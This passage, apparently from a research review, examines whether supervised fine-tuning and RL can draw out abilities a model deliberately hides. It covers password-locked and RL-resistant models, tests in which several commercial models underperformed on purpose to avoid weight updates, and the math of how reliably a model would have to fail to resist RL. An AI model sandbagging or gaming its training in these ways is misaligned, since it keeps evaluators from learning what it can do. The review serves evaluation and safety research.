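Greenblatt and colleagues had recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code critiques with rewards alone. Their models differed from the later ones in several ways at once:

| | Password-locked models, 2024 | Resistant models, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before RL | Imitates a weaker model, which is sometimes right | Aims to fail, or follows a rule that ignores the question |
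| Variety of attempts | Some right and some wrong | Different wording, but few useful differences in reward |
| Kind of model | About 7 billion parameters, no extended reasoning | 14 billion parameters, reasons about how to underperform |
| RL method | Expert iteration and direct preference optimisation (DPO) | GRPO |

The starting behaviour is probably the most important difference. A model that aims to fail holds back the right answers that RL could build on, some of which a model imitating a weaker one would still give. This makes it more like the 2024 models that started from random tokens. In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk on the 2024 experiments, Roger (2025) said that the RL results were stronger than the team had expected, and that the way improvement had spread during RL was perhaps "a bit too lucky".

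Variety among a model's attempts helps RL only if the attempts earn different rewards. After locking, the coding model's attempts at a problem shared less wording than the original model's, yet RL still failed. The locked model passed about 20% of test cases, so some of its rewards may have been above zero. But it may have passed the same easy tests each time, and partial credit would then give every attempt about the same score.

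Reasoning may have helped the later models to fail reliably. A model that writes out its thoughts can notice the trigger, decide to underperform and plan its errors in every attempt. The 2024 models simply imitated weaker answers, without such a plan. Relying on an initial decision could also make the underperformance easier to remove, because an update that changed that decision might restore good performance on many problems at once. Nobody has tested whether SFT worked in this way.

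The choice of algorithm seems less likely to explain the shortest-answer result. Expert iteration would have trained that model on its correct answers, most of which would be cases where the shortest option happened to be right. Jang and colleagues still suspect that GRPO is unusually easy to resist, because it scores each attempt only against others in the same group, whereas proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares attempts with a separately trained estimate of the expected reward. They expect the basic problem to remain under any method that learns from the model's own attempts.

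No experiment has put both kinds of model through the same RL, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. The best evidence comes from comparing weak and strong locks, which suggests that reliable failure matters a great deal. Jang and colleagues report that making the resistant models took extensive trial and error, and they tested one model family with one implementation of GRPO. Their results show that a model can resist RL of this kind, though a different or longer training run might have overcome the resistance.

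Both generations of models share a further limitation. Roger points out that the researchers trained the password-locked models to give the right answers when the password was present, and the conditional models of 2026 likewise learned good answers for ordinary prompts. A scheming model might instead hide something it had never shown in training, such as a new way to break into a computer that it would work out with general reasoning. Roger suggested an experiment on a model that is good at both mathematics and Welsh. Researchers would train it to be bad at mathematics in Welsh, then try to elicit good mathematics in Welsh. His team had not run the experiment by the time of the talk.

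### Whether one slip could undo the avoidance

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in March 2025, argued that this avoidance might be unstable. If a model that is withholding many kinds of good behaviour produces one of them by mistake, RL rewards that behaviour and makes it more likely. The update might also weaken the model's general tendency to underperform, so that it begins to try other behaviours it had been withholding. RL would then reinforce those too, and the process could repeat until the model no longer avoids good behaviour.

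How fast this happens depends on how much reinforcing a slip on one problem raises the slip rate on others. In an invented example, a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems per step and slips once in 100,000 attempts. The first slip should come after about 6 steps. If every reinforced slip doubles the slip rate on all the problems, the next would take about 3 more steps and the one after that less than 2. Ten slips would take about 12 steps and raise the rate to 1%, where ordinary RL works well. If a slip affected only its own problem, the model would need a separate slip on each, which would take about 6,250 steps for a typical problem.

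To keep avoiding the good behaviour, a model would have to let RL improve some of its behaviour while keeping the change from spreading to the rest. Greenblatt thought this policy might be hard to maintain. Even a few mistakes could then be enough to remove the avoidance.

Greenblatt's evidence was mixed. Training on demonstrations had generalised well in the password-locked models, often from one subject to another, as a cascade requires. RL had needed a reasonable number of samples rather than very few, which he took as some evidence against a rapid cascade. Training on mediocre answers had produced little or no overshoot. In another test, the team trained locked models on varying amounts of mediocre work before running RL. A small amount seemed to help the RL, but the results were inconclusive. Greenblatt also doubted that these models understood that they were sandbagging, and a model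 that did might behave differently.

The later experiments don't settle the question either. The weakly locked coding model improved steadily under RL, which is consistent with a cascade but also with ordinary learning from frequent successes. A slip might have spread in the shortest-answer model, which gave way after about 500 steps, but that was a single run. The biology model is the best evidence that improvement can stay contained, because RL made it better on untagged questions and worse on tagged ones within the same run. But its successes on untagged questions were not slips, since it had never withheld those answers.

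To test the effect of slips directly, Greenblatt proposed taking a model that understands its situation, training it to reliably avoid one type of action, then training it on a few attempts that contain that action and measuring what else changes. Neither of the later studies did this.

### What unmodified models do

Researchers had trained all the resistant models to fail. Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading commercial models would underperform without such training. They gave the models questions about hazardous biology along with varying amounts of information about a supposed RL run. In the condition with the least information, they told the model only that it was in RL and that its answers would change its weights. In the condition with the most information, they also told it to underperform on some topics to preserve its values.

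Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the responses. It counted a response as exploration hacking only if the model underperformed to avoid an update to its weights, not if it held back because the content was dangerous. When the 11 models had the least information, exploration hacking on WMDP questions averaged 0.2% and average accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. When they had the most, exploration hacking averaged 7.1% and accuracy fell by 14.6 points. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45, but most of the other models that held back gave safety as their reason.

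The high figures come from prompts that came close to telling models to behave this way. In one response, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that it would answer incorrectly "to assist with your training goal of safe exploration", which reads more like obedience than resistance. These results show that some models can follow such a strategy when it is given in the prompt.

The rates were higher when models found the information for themselves. Here, 12 models received a neutral prompt and could read files describing the training and the consequences of a high score. Exploration hacking averaged 17.9% with the least informative files and 23.3% with the most informative. With the least informative files, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 80%, and it and Gemini 2.5 Pro together accounted for more than half of the cases. Each model had only 20 trials per condition, and Claude Sonnet 4 again judged all the responses,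 including its own.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues found exploration-hacking reasoning in about 10% of trials. They used a fictional military scenario in which models could open files that revealed the training and how to score highly. In most trials, the model instead tried to score well or submitted a middling answer.

Jang and colleagues conclude that leading models do not exploration hack spontaneously. The average of 17.9% counts slightly against this, though the files had pointed the models toward the idea. Their observation that models often reason about the strategy without acting on it is better supported. When given the most informative files, Claude Opus 4.5 read them in 65% of trials and reasoned strategically in 45%, but deliberately underperformed in only 5%.

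These tests are not evidence that the models could resist RL, because they involved no training. To resist RL, a model would have to fail consistently over thousands of attempts while updates change its weights. If a model acted on its plan in 80% of attempts and succeeded in the rest, about 97% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success for RL to reinforce. To keep 95% of groups free of successes, it would have to act on the plan in about 99.7% of attempts.

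## Using demonstrations and rewards together

Demonstrations can make successes common enough for reinforcement learning (RL) to find them. The usual sequence is a short stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), until the model gives good answers reasonably often, followed by RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as the industry standard for building reasoning models. If SFT raises the success rate from 0.01% to 1%, the number of groups of 16 attempts that contain a success rises from one or two in every 1,000 to about 149. SFT on weak demonstrations tends to leave a model near the demonstrator's level, but RL can take it further because the rewards do not depend on how good the demonstrator was.

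### A few better answers before RL

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tried the sequence on their password-locked models, which imitated Pythia-1B when the password was absent. Before running RL, they trained the models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which performs better than Pythia-1B but much worse than the locked models do with the password. For comparison, they also ran RL without this initial training, and on models that had learned to imitate Pythia-7B from the start.

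Warm-starting RL with SFT often produced high scores in fewer steps than RL alone. But the best time to stop SFT was before accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising, so an evaluator who waited for that plateau would have begun RL from a worse starting point.

Redwood Research later treated the benefit of the warm start as tentative. The warm start could have helped just by making Pythia-7B's correct answers more common, so the benefit does not show that a few mediocre examples make a sandbagging model try anything better than those examples.

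### How imitation narrows what RL samples

The way Greenblatt and colleagues measured accuracy may partly explain why stopping early worked better, though they don't give a reason themselves. They graded each model on its most probable answer, whereas RL trains the model on all the answers it samples. SFT can improve the most probable answer while making the alternatives much rarer.

Suppose a model uses the demonstrated method on 60% of its attempts and a second method on 40%, and some problems can be solved only with the second method. Nearly every group of 16 attempts at such a problem includes at least one that uses the second method. If further SFT cuts that method's share to 0.1%, only about one group in 63 does. The same training may raise the model's accuracy, because the demonstrated method solves most of the other problems.

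*Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this narrowing on mathematics problems. SFT on one correct solution per problem raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt. But after about 100 steps of RL, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had dropped. The model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, fell as low as 0.01, which is about what it would be if the model always gave one token a probability of 99.9%.

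Kang and colleagues tested how well a model's score after SFT predicts its score after RL. They trained hundreds of models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and graded them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Among versions of Llama3-8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. In another comparison, eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score after SFT than two passes, but a lower score after RL. Qwen3-4B scored highest after RL when it had no SFT first, even though SFT alone raised its score substantially.

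Two other measurements predicted the final result better. The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and accuracy after RL, for models that differed in how many examples they had trained on and how many times they had trained on them. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the models by the measurement gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy after RL.

| Measured after SFT, before RL | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
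|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on demonstrations left out of training | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

An evaluator can therefore save several versions of the model during SFT, give each one 64 attempts at a set of problems, and start RL from the version that solves the most problems at least once. Choosing a version this way requires only a grader. Sampling that many long answers takes a lot of compute, but much less than running RL from every version, since a single RL run in these experiments took up to five days.

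Stopping SFT too early can also hurt. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human-written solutions to hard mathematics problems. Training for many passes led the model to memorise the solutions, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human style. Kang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of SFT, two passes over half the examples usually worked better than one pass over all of them.

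Skipping SFT was reasonable for these models because none of them was hiding an ability. It may not be reasonable for a sandbagging model, which might never succeed without SFT. SFT restored the performance of the strongly locked coding model of 2026 after RL had failed.

### Starting from part of a correct solution

An evaluator can also use a demonstration without training the model to imitate it. The model receives the opening of a correct solution, writes the rest, and earns a reward if its final answer is right. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so it doesn't matter much if the opening is in an unfamiliar style.

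Starting from partial solutions helps because the model succeeds often enough for RL to teach it the remaining steps. Suppose a solution has three hard steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. A full attempt succeeds once in a million. If the evaluator supplies the first two steps, the model succeeds once in 100, often enough for RL to teach it the third. The evaluator can then supply only the first step, and the model again succeeds about once in 100, because it has already learned the third. Finally, the model starts from scratch. Finding the first success at each stage takes a few hundred attempts in total instead of a million. Setlur and colleagues prove that in some cases ordinary RL needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the answer, while RL with partial solutions needs far fewer.

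The researchers tested the method on 1,000 mathematics problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model had solved each problem once, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They then ran RL on the 1,000 original problems and 3,000 versions that included the opening of a solution. For comparison, they trained a model with SFT on the same solutions followed by RL, using the same total compute. On the original problems, with no opening supplied, the model trained from partial solutions scored more than 45 percentage points higher than the comparison model, with over three times its accuracy. The gains also carried over to contest problems outside the training set.

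Finding the solutions takes the most computation. A model that solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10 million attempts to solve 1,000 problems. Ordinary RL finds successes no faster and typically learns from each one only briefly, whereas a stored solution can serve as the starting point for thousands of new attempts. Even counting the initial search, Setlur and colleagues reached a given level of reward with about half the computation that SFT followed by RL needed.

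The opening can come from a model other than the one being trained. Setlur and colleagues gave the Llama model openings written by Qwen3-4B, a model from a different family, and these worked about as well as its own. This matters for sandbagging, because a model that reliably avoids success would never produce a correct solution from which to take an opening.

Full human solutions had worked poorly for SFT, but Qu and colleagues found that their openings helped RL. They chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and for each they looked for the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once. They then ran RL on equal numbers of problems with and without openings. Given 16 attempts at each hard problem and no help, the trained model solved about 10% more of them than a model trained with standard RL.

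An evaluator wants to know how the model does without help, so the improvement has to carry over to problems with no opening. Qu and colleagues think it carries over because the model often revisits the supplied steps as it reasons, and so practises working from positions it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or mention anything from the opening. It then did better on problems with openings but worse on problems without them.

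A model given a mediocre opening won't necessarily stick to a mediocre approach. Setlur and colleagues tracked one problem on which the model at first used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in about 90% of its attempts, because many of the openings mentioned it. During RL, the model used the theorem less and less and shifted toward an approach that had initially appeared in under 2% of its attempts. The researchers tracked a single problem and identified approaches by keyword search, so the result shows only that a model can depart from the opening.

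Both teams worked with models that were trying to succeed. Giving a sandbagging model a partial solution might work well, since it could take the model past the point where it would normally plan its mistakes. But the model could still get the ending wrong on purpose. If it did so every time, the reward would stay at zero until the partial solution was long enough to reveal the answer.

### Adding easier problems

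Simpler problems are easy to produce when a program can generate them, but only some kinds help. Prakash and Buvanesh taught their small model to solve graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each by adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training problems. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model often learned to explore two branches and then answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections without backtracking. In both cases, it solved the easy half of its training problems and made no progress on the hard half.

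When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard mathematics problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below the point it reached by training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to interference, in which RL concentrates on problems that already earn rewards and the resulting changes to the model can hold back progress on the rest. In a smaller test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while learning went much better with a closely related easy problem.

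The two teams' results are consistent if an easy problem helps only when it requires the same skill as the hard problem. Searching five branches of five nodes takes the same procedure as searching ten branches of ten, but two math contest problems may require mostly different skills.

Easier problems may be even less useful against a model that sandbags only on hard ones. In Roger's 2023 addition experiment, the tiny models had never sandbagged on easy sums, so they could get those right while still failing the hard ones. That may be why including easy sums in RL did so little to improve performance on hard ones.

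### Credit for good steps, and human corrections

A model can also learn from the correct part of a failed attempt. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proposes rewarding the correct steps at the start of an attempt and penalising only the wrong steps. An attempt that goes wrong at step 2 then receives a different reward from one that goes wrong at step 7, so the model can learn even when every final answer is wrong.

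This requires a grader that can find the first error, and the failure of progress rewards on the star-shaped graphs shows that credit for steps may teach a model nothing useful. A sandbagging model could also earn credit for sound early steps and then fail at the end, so its reward would rise during training while its success rate stayed at zero.

Human edits, which Redwood Research has proposed, could help here too, since a person can supply the one step an attempt was missing. People could also rate how well the model did on parts of a task. Both take expert time, because somebody has to follow each attempt closely enough to see where it went wrong.

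Training on a person's correction is still imitation, so it could cause some of the same problems as SFT on human writing. An evaluator could avoid this by using RL to train the model to continue from the corrected attempt. Redwood Research presents these edits as an idea to test, and asks whether current models' written reasoning is too unlike human reasoning for people to correct effectively.

### Pooling the attempts of several models

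Redwood Research also suggests running RL on several different models at once and training all of them on the best attempt any of them makes. Suppose one model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task and two others each succeed on 0.01%. Almost all the successes come from the first model, but all three learn from them. This requires more sampling, and it helps little if the models all fail on the same problems.

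The proposal targets models that deliberately avoid a behaviour. To keep the behaviour out of training, every model in the pool would have to avoid it, so they would all need to set the same limit on what they do. If one model showed the behaviour, training would push all of them toward it, and they would then need to settle on a new shared limit. This would be hard for models that cannot communicate, but perhaps less hard for models trained on similar data, which might set similar limits without coordinating.

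Redwood Research gives no experimental results for pooling. The nearest evidence from sandbagging models is the 2026 coding experiment, in which SFT on the better half of a smaller model's solutions was enough to unlock a larger model. The smaller model was not sandbagging, so the experiment did not test whether several sandbagging models could unlock one another by pooling their good attempts. Openings borrowed from a different model family have also worked, which suggests a variant in which the models share only the first part of each good attempt and each finishes it in its own way.

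### What still stops the combination

For the most advanced abilities, there may be no good opening to share. If a task is beyond every available expert and every other model, nobody can write a first step that is known to lead to a solution. Qu and colleagues faced a mild form of this difficulty. For some problems, no opening they tried led to a success, so they used a short, randomly chosen one. Without some other source of successes, such training can end with the same result as RL alone, a low score from which the evaluator can learn little about the model.

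A faulty scorer causes a different kind of failure, in which training appears to be working. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are correct, 5% are wrong but persuasive, and the rest are obviously wrong. The scorer gives 1 to every correct answer and to half of the persuasive wrong ones, and 0 to everything else, so the average reward is 0.035. Basic RL reinforces each kind of answer in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the overall average. This product is about 0.010 for correct answers and 0.023 for persuasive wrong ones, so training favours the persuasive wrong answers from the start.

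Demonstrations can help here too. If SFT first raises the share of correct answers to 20% and persuasive wrong answers stay at 5%, the push becomes about 0.155 toward correct answers and 0.014 toward persuasive wrong ones, a ratio of about eleven to one. But SFT could make the problem worse if the model picks up an expert's confident style without the expert's accuracy, because its wrong answers would then be more persuasive.

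A scorer that can be fooled also lets a sandbagging model keep hiding its ability during RL, because the model can earn high rewards with answers that only look good. If the evaluator uses the same scorer for the final grade, the result will overstate what the model has shown. A stricter final check would correct that, but the score could then be far below what the model can do, because training never required the model to use its full ability.

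When Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded code according to another model's ratings, performance eventually declined. They could see the decline because they also ran the programs and compared the output with the right answer. On a task where nobody can check the answers independently, an evaluator would see only the rising reward.

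## What a fine-tuning result shows about the model

A large gain after fine-tuning suggests that the original model had a hidden ability, and a flat result suggests that it had none, but either inference can be wrong even when the scorer is sound.

### Reading a gain and reading a flat result

A score can rise after fine-tuning because training uncovered an existing ability, taught a new one, or taught the model how to present its answers. Suppose a model correctly solves 60% of a set of maths problems but puts only half of those answers where the grader checks, so it scores 30%. Training that fixes only the presentation doubles the score without making the model better at maths. The first score understated the model's ability, since a person reading its answers would have found all the correct ones.

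Who might misuse a model determines whether it matters that training taught an ability rather than uncovered it. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so an ability that a little training teaches is about as dangerous as one it uncovers. If users can only send prompts, the evaluator needs to know what the model can already do, and a taught ability would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

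A lack of improvement after fine-tuning has even more possible causes. The model may be unable to do the task, the demonstrations may be poor or hard for it to imitate, the training run may have a fault such as a bad learning rate, or the model may never have produced a successful attempt during reinforcement learning (RL).

A flat result should reassure an evaluator more when the training reliably brings out abilities the model has. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can do the task, and that training never raises the score of a model that can't. If training brings out a real ability 95% of the time, a flat result should lower that probability to about 5%. If it does so only half the time, the probability should fall only to about 33%.

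### Success within many attempts

How to interpret a gain from RL depends partly on whether RL gives models new abilities or mainly makes them use old ones more reliably. The dispute over this question intensified in 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before RL, called base models, with the same models after it, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

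An invented example with two problems shows how RL can raise the score on a single attempt and lower pass@k:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average on one attempt | Average within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly with Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the RL-trained model could.

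A model might reach a right answer by luck if it has enough attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are even less likely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

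Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's answers had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning from its R1 model, and this version solved more problems than the base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while RL, as then practised, only made existing ones more frequent.

If they are right, a gain from RL usually reflects something the model could already do occasionally, whereas a gain from SFT on many answers from a stronger model may mean the training taught the model something new. An ability the model shows only occasionally can still be dangerous, because when a computer can check the result, as in an attempt to break into a server, an attacker can let the model try 256 times.

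### The replies

One reply is that pass@k overstates what base models can do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher after RL than before at every *k* up to 1,024. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the team checked some of that model's judgements by hand.

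The same team offers a proof that RL favours sound reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its attempts. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, so half of the model's right answers come from flawed reasoning. But the average advantage in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is about +1.9 for sound attempts and −0.2 for flawed ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

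This weakens the claim that RL reduces what a model can do, but it doesn't show that RL creates abilities. The proof applies only to a model that already reasons correctly some of the time, because RL needs sound attempts to reinforce. The reply is also in tension with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. But those checks covered only a few dozen problems, and the automatic judge could also make errors.

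Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what the fall means. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256. That training can still make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails on other problems it used to solve. New abilities could therefore appear during RL even while overall pass@k falls.

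Qwen2.5-Math-7B began solving some problems early in RL training that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training problems, average accuracy on one attempt at two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An evaluator who stops training early can therefore get nearly all of the accuracy gain and avoid most of the loss.

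Another experiment updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a group, but here each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from that answer. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve. It fits the opposing view at least as well, because these updates never rewarded a correct answer. Discouraging common mistakes made other answers more likely, and some of those were right, which suggests that the model could already produce them at a very low rate. Failing 256 times doesn't rule that out, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256. The experiments also used only one set of training problems and models of about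 7 billion parameters.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the problems a model stops solving after RL are mainly borderline ones, which the base model solves only rarely. If the right approach appears in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has an 85% chance of not including it, so training can settle on a wrong approach before the right one appears. An evaluator should therefore give the model many attempts both before and after RL, and count a problem as within reach if either version solves it. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), RL can at first narrow the range of problems a model solves and later widen it, so longer training may reverse the loss.

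### Building new skills from old ones

Nobody knows everything a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to tell what RL added. Several teams have therefore built small artificial tasks in which they control what the model has learned.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate functions that change strings of text. For example, one might reverse a string and another might double each letter. RL then taught the model to apply one function to the result of another, including in pairings it had not seen. The skill extended to chains of more than two functions. SFT, which trains the model to predict the next token, achieved none of this on the same data.

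Other experiments show limits to this result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each skill was a calculation in a small number system, and the RL problems chained three to five of them. RL helped a great deal if the model had first seen two-part examples in SFT, but without them it brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill. Perhaps the jump to three parts was too large for the model to succeed even occasionally. *OMEGA* (2025) rewarded mathematical skills only one at a time. Models often scored above 69% on each skill, but they usually failed when a problem required two together, and they scored near zero on most tests that required a new strategy.

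How far a task lies beyond what a model already knows may explain much of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL improved pass@128 by up to 42% on problems slightly harder than those in the model's original training, but brought no gains on problems this training had already covered or on problems far beyond it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus.

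RL can do something between uncovering an existing ability and teaching a new one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that could already perform single steps and had a weak tendency to combine them. RL trained it to carry out complete procedures. Prompting alone might not have brought out those procedures before the training. If a model's weights are public, evaluators should treat such an ability as available to attackers, who could run the same training.

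A test before training can miss the few successes that RL needs. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a small Gemma model from Google solved none of 150 new problems in 64 attempts at each. The researchers later found that, before RL, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems reserved for RL at least once in 64 attempts.

### Gains from almost no information

Some gains from RL are too large to be explained by the information in the training alone. Chen and colleagues cite work in which RL improved scores with very small training sets or imperfect rewards. A model can hardly learn a whole field of mathematics from one or two problems, and it can't learn any from a reward unrelated to correctness. Such gains must come mostly from things the model could already do, so they seem at first to be strong evidence of a hidden ability.

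However, part of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers. Graders in this field usually look for the final answer inside a box, which the model has to write in a particular notation. RL rewards the model for boxing its answer as well as for getting it right. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's score rose on every benchmark they used. They therefore attribute gains from short RL runs partly to better instruction following.

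Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it the expected answer format, without making it better at the task. To check for this, an evaluator can grade the model leniently both before and after fine-tuning, for example by having a person or another model find the final answer wherever it appears. If most of the gain disappears, the model mainly learned the format.

### Checks that narrow the explanation

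Fine-tuning a comparison model that is known not to be underperforming deliberately shows how much the procedure itself raises scores. If the same demonstrations raise the suspect model's score by 35 points and the comparison model's by 10, learning the format and getting used to the task might account for about 10 of the 35 points, which leaves 25 to explain. This comparison matters because, in the UK auditing game, a single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of benign models too.

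The comparison is more informative when the models are closely matched. The game's comparison model was much smaller than most of the suspects, and a weaker model may gain less from a demonstration because it has less skill to draw on. An earlier version of the suspect model would be a closer match, if the evaluator has reason to believe that version was trying.

Varying the amount of training data helps show whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught it. If one demonstration adds 30 points and 500 add 32, the model probably had the ability already. If the score climbs steadily with every extra hundred examples, teaching is more likely. This is only a tendency, since the password-locked models needed a few hundred one-letter answers on MMLU even though they had the ability all along.

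Testing the trained model on other tasks shows whether it learned more than the training examples contained. If chemistry demonstrations raise a model's virology score, its knowledge of virology can't have come from those demonstrations. But transfer alone doesn't prove that the model had a hidden ability before training. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the newly learned skill of combining functions also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's separate parts.

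Trying both SFT and RL is most useful when one of them fails:

| SFT | RL | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score rises | The model can reach the higher level, whether or not it could before |
| Score rises | Score stays flat | RL found too few successes, perhaps because the model avoided them |
| Score stays flat | Score rises | The demonstrations were weak or hard for the model to imitate |
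| Score stays flat | Score stays flat | The model may be unable, but poor demonstrations combined with poor exploration would look the same |

A fault in the training can produce any of the flat results. To check for this, the evaluator can run the same code on an easier version of the task that the model should be able to learn. The evaluator can also lock a copy of the suspect model on a similar task that it performs openly, then check that the procedure unlocks it. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest using locked models to stress-test elicitation methods. A successful test rules out many faults, but a deliberately locked copy may be easier to unlock than the original.

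### How far locked models stand in for real ones

The strongest evidence on SFT and RL as elicitation methods comes from models that researchers locked on purpose. These differ in several ways from a model that came to hide an ability on its own:

| How locked models differ | Effect on results for SFT | Effect on results for RL |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trained the good behaviour directly | Too favourable | Probably too favourable |
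| Without the password, the 2024 models still attempt the task | Little effect | Too favourable |
| A simple rule decides when the model performs well | Probably too favourable | Probably too favourable |
| Researchers trained the models of 2025 and 2026 specifically to fail | Unclear | Perhaps too unfavourable |

The first difference is the most serious for SFT. A real model might have the knowledge without having practised the task as the locked models did, so the finding that one demonstration often suffices is a best case. Prior practice also helps RL, since a single rewarded success can make the model use its practised skill on other problems.

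The 2024 models still attempted the task without the password, and sometimes succeeded, which a real model might not do. This difference matters much more for RL because RL, unlike SFT, depends on the model's own attempts.

The bias could sometimes go the other way. An ordinary model that underperforms for some mundane reason may succeed far more often than the locked mathematics model did, and RL would then work better on it.

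Both fine-tuning methods probably work better here because the lock is simple. A password-locked model only checks for one phrase, and training that weakens this rule restores performance on every task at once. A real model's underperformance might depend on its situation in many ways, so training that removes it on one task might not remove it on another. A developer who wanted to deceive auditors could also train a model to resist fine-tuning, which nobody did to these models.

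The later models failed reliably because researchers had trained them to. A real model that sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) without such training might succeed by accident more often, and RL could then reinforce those successes. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that sandbags by reasoning about its situation could be easier to catch than theirs, because it might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, or harder, because it might adapt to whatever the evaluator tries.

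The results for SFT and the 2024 results for RL are probably optimistic about how easily fine-tuning elicits hidden capabilities. Even if one demonstration unlocked a password-locked model, an evaluator facing a naturally sandbagging model should plan for many more and should not be reassured when a handful fail. Nobody knows how many more are needed, because nobody has a naturally sandbagging model whose true ability they can measure.

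### How developers have used these methods

Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that major AI companies planned to use fine-tuning in their capability evaluations. OpenAI published a large evaluation of this kind in August 2025, when it was deciding whether to release its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the worst harm someone could do by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Tests of the released version would have missed this harm because an attacker can train away the model's refusals.

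The team imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They relied mainly on RL, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, training it on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately training it on hacking challenges. For hacking, they also briefly tried SFT and extra supporting software, and found them "minimally effective".

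Even after this training, the model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both fields. In biology, it added at most a little to what people could already do with other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level.

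OpenAI planned to release the weights, so it didn't need to know whether training had uncovered existing abilities or taught new ones. The RL run was clearly working in biology, where scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The comparison with other open models was cautious because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, which understated what an attacker could do with them.

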